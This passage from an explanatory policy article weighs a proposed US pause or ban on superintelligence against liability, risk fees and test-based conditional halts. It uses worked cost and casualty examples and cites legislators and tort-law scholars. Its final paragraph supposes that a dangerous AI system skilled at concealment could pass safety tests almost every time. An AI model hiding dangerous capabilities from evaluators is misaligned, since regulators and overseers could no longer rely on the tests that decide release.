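In the invented example, the system does $10 billion of expected harm without the precaution. The precaution costs $2 billion and reduces the expected harm to $5 billion, for a total cost to society of $7 billion. The table shows society's expected gain or loss under each policy, assuming the system is worth as much to society as it earns for the developer.

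| Value of the system | Liability alone | A remedy that secures the precaution | A ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | −$7 billion | −$4 billion | 0 |
| $8 billion | −$2 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion | 0 |

Under liability alone, the developer releases the system without the precaution in every row, because its own expected loss is only $1.3 billion. A ban is better than liability alone if the system is worth less than $10 billion, but worse than a remedy that ensures the developer takes the precaution if the system is worth more than $7 billion. Between those two values, a ban improves on liability alone but blocks a product that would be worth having if the developer took the precaution.

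The middle column assumes a remedy that makes the developer take the precaution but doesn't stop the release, which can happen under the simple negligence rule. A correctly calculated risk fee would also stop the release in the first row, so it would never do worse than a ban. A ban is therefore most useful where a fee would fail because nobody can estimate the risk, the developer couldn't pay, or nobody can check that the developer took the precaution.

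Lawmakers who don't know the risk can ask how high it would have to be to justify a ban. For the system worth $20 billion, a ban is better than liability alone if the chance of the trillion-dollar accident is above 2%. If another remedy would make the developer take the precaution, a ban is better than that remedy only if the chance of the accident without the precaution is above 3.6%.

### Harm that nobody can undo

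A government can usually let people try something and stop it if it goes badly. That doesn't work if the first failure is permanent, so the possibility of learning more becomes a reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose experts think a system is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 2% chance of causing the trillion-dollar accident, so they put the overall chance at 1%. The system is worth $12 billion to society, and no precaution would reduce the risk. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so releasing it now brings an expected gain of $2 billion. Suppose also that a year of testing would show whether the system is harmless, but the delay would reduce the value of a harmless system to $11 billion. The government would then allow a harmless system and stop a dangerous one, whose expected harm would be $20 billion. Waiting therefore brings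 an expected gain of $5.5 billion, since society has an even chance of gaining $11 billion or nothing.

This argument supports a pause better than a permanent ban. It also depends on learning something during the pause. If testing revealed nothing, society would face the same choice a year later, having lost a year's benefits.

Publishing a model's weights has some of this permanence, because the developer can't recall the copies. Extinction would be completely permanent, and people don't agree on what value to assign to it. The earlier estimate, based on the American value of preventing a death, was $110 quadrillion. At that value, banning a system worth $20 billion would be justified if its chance of causing extinction exceeded about one in 5.5 million. No test could distinguish a chance that small from zero. People who also count future generations would set the acceptable chance even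 lower.

Comparing the deaths a pause would cause with the deaths it would prevent avoids having to put a price on life. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that nothing else would. A one-year pause would then result in six million more deaths. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so the pause would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If that chance is 5%, the median expert estimate in the survey Friedman cites, the pause would have to remove only 1.5% of the risk to be worthwhile.

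On the same assumptions, a 50-year ban would lead to 300 million more deaths. To offset them, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 3.75 percentage points, three-quarters of the median expert's estimate of that chance. Supporters can reply that narrower systems would prevent many of those deaths, and Casar said that the bill would leave room for medical breakthroughs because it doesn't pause all AI. Counting future generations would also strengthen their case. But on this calculation, someone could reasonably support the pause and oppose the permanent ban.

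### Definitions, rivals abroad and lost knowledge

The ban's definition of superintelligence fits the danger but is hard to apply, because testers might have to build a system to find out whether it could disempower humanity, and the bill forbids building one that could. The pause is easy to apply because it limits training operations, so officials can judge a system before it exists. But that limit fits the danger less well, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years, and the pause would no longer cover it. A fixed limit would also catch large models that turned out to be harmless.

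Foreign developers are a more serious difficulty. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. If banning the system in the example had a 50% chance of leading a foreign developer to release an equally dangerous one that didn't benefit Americans, the ban would prevent only $5 billion of expected harm. It would then be better than liability alone only if the American system was worth less than $5 billion, instead of $10 billion.

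The likelihood of such a replacement depends on whether foreign developers could build superintelligence by themselves. If they rely on American chips and copy American methods, a pause in the United States would slow them as well. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and to use export controls, which restrict what American companies can sell abroad. Liability would work no better than a ban against a foreign developer with no American assets, since a court would have nothing to seize. The objection therefore applies to any purely national remedy, but it is stronger against a ban because a ban also means giving up the domestic product.

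A pause could also slow safety research. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but some dangers may appear only in more capable ones. Fewer warning incidents would mean fewer people hurt, but also less evidence for officials deciding whether to end the pause. If chips improved during the pause, developers might afterwards advance in one large step instead of several smaller ones that they could check along the way.

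Opponents also doubt that a government department could regulate AI well. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, accepts that the dangers are real. It points to losses at the Postal Service and the national passenger railway, but concedes that they don't prove an AI regulator would fail. Its stronger objection is that the department would be open to political pressure, because a cabinet secretary answers to the president and the pause would last until the department had a full staff and clear rules. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by approving weak rules, and one who disliked the AI companies could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

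Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between the United States and China.

### Should courts or regulators lead?

Several people who expect severe risks from AI would not start with a ban, though they disagree about what should come first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that tort law should support regulation but can't replace it. Tort law already applies to AI developers and encourages them to take better precautions before legislatures act. But courts act slowly, their decisions on a new technology are hard to predict, and damages deter poorly when they exceed what anyone could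 pay.

Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should lead and regulation should fill the gaps. In his view the basic problem is that developers expose other people to risks without paying for them, and liability makes them pay. A regulator would have to keep working out which precautions to require as the technology changed, whereas a developer that bore the full cost of an accident would look for precautions itself.

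The disagreement is partly about which law to assess. Existing tort law has the weaknesses that van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung describe. Weil is defending the reformed version he wants, which would deal much better with a $50 billion accident, and with a trillion-dollar one if warning incidents were common. But winning those reforms may be no easier than creating a regulator.

The two sides are fairly close on extinction. Weil's backstop for catastrophes that come without warning is approval before release, and refusing approval bans that particular system. Nobody knows how often a smaller accident will come before a catastrophe, so it seems risky to wait until the courts fail before giving a regulator the power to refuse approval.

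### A halt that depends on test results

A law could require a developer to stop only when tests find a specified danger, and let it resume once it has removed that danger. Major AI developers have said they would pause under similar conditions, if their technology became difficult to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards. Sanders' office cited these statements and complained that none of the developers had taken meaningful steps to back them up, according to MeriTalk. Casar objected to leaving such decisions to each company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

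The value of a conditional halt depends on how often the tests miss a dangerous system. Take again a system that is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 2% chance of causing the trillion-dollar accident, but suppose that it is worth only $8 billion. Without any tests, a ban is better than a release, because the expected harm is $10 billion. Now let m be the share of dangerous systems that pass the test, and assume that every harmless one passes. In billions of dollars, society's expected gain is

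½ × 8 + ½ × m × (8 − 20) = 4 − 6m

This is above zero if m is less than two-thirds. When the harm is limited, a conditional halt would therefore be better than a ban even if the test caught only a little over a third of the dangerous systems.

The test would need to be far better if the risk were extinction. Suppose the dangerous version instead has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone, which is an expected harm of $1.1 trillion at the price used earlier. The conditional halt is then better than a ban only if the test catches more than 99% of dangerous systems, and a system that was good at concealment might pass almost every time.
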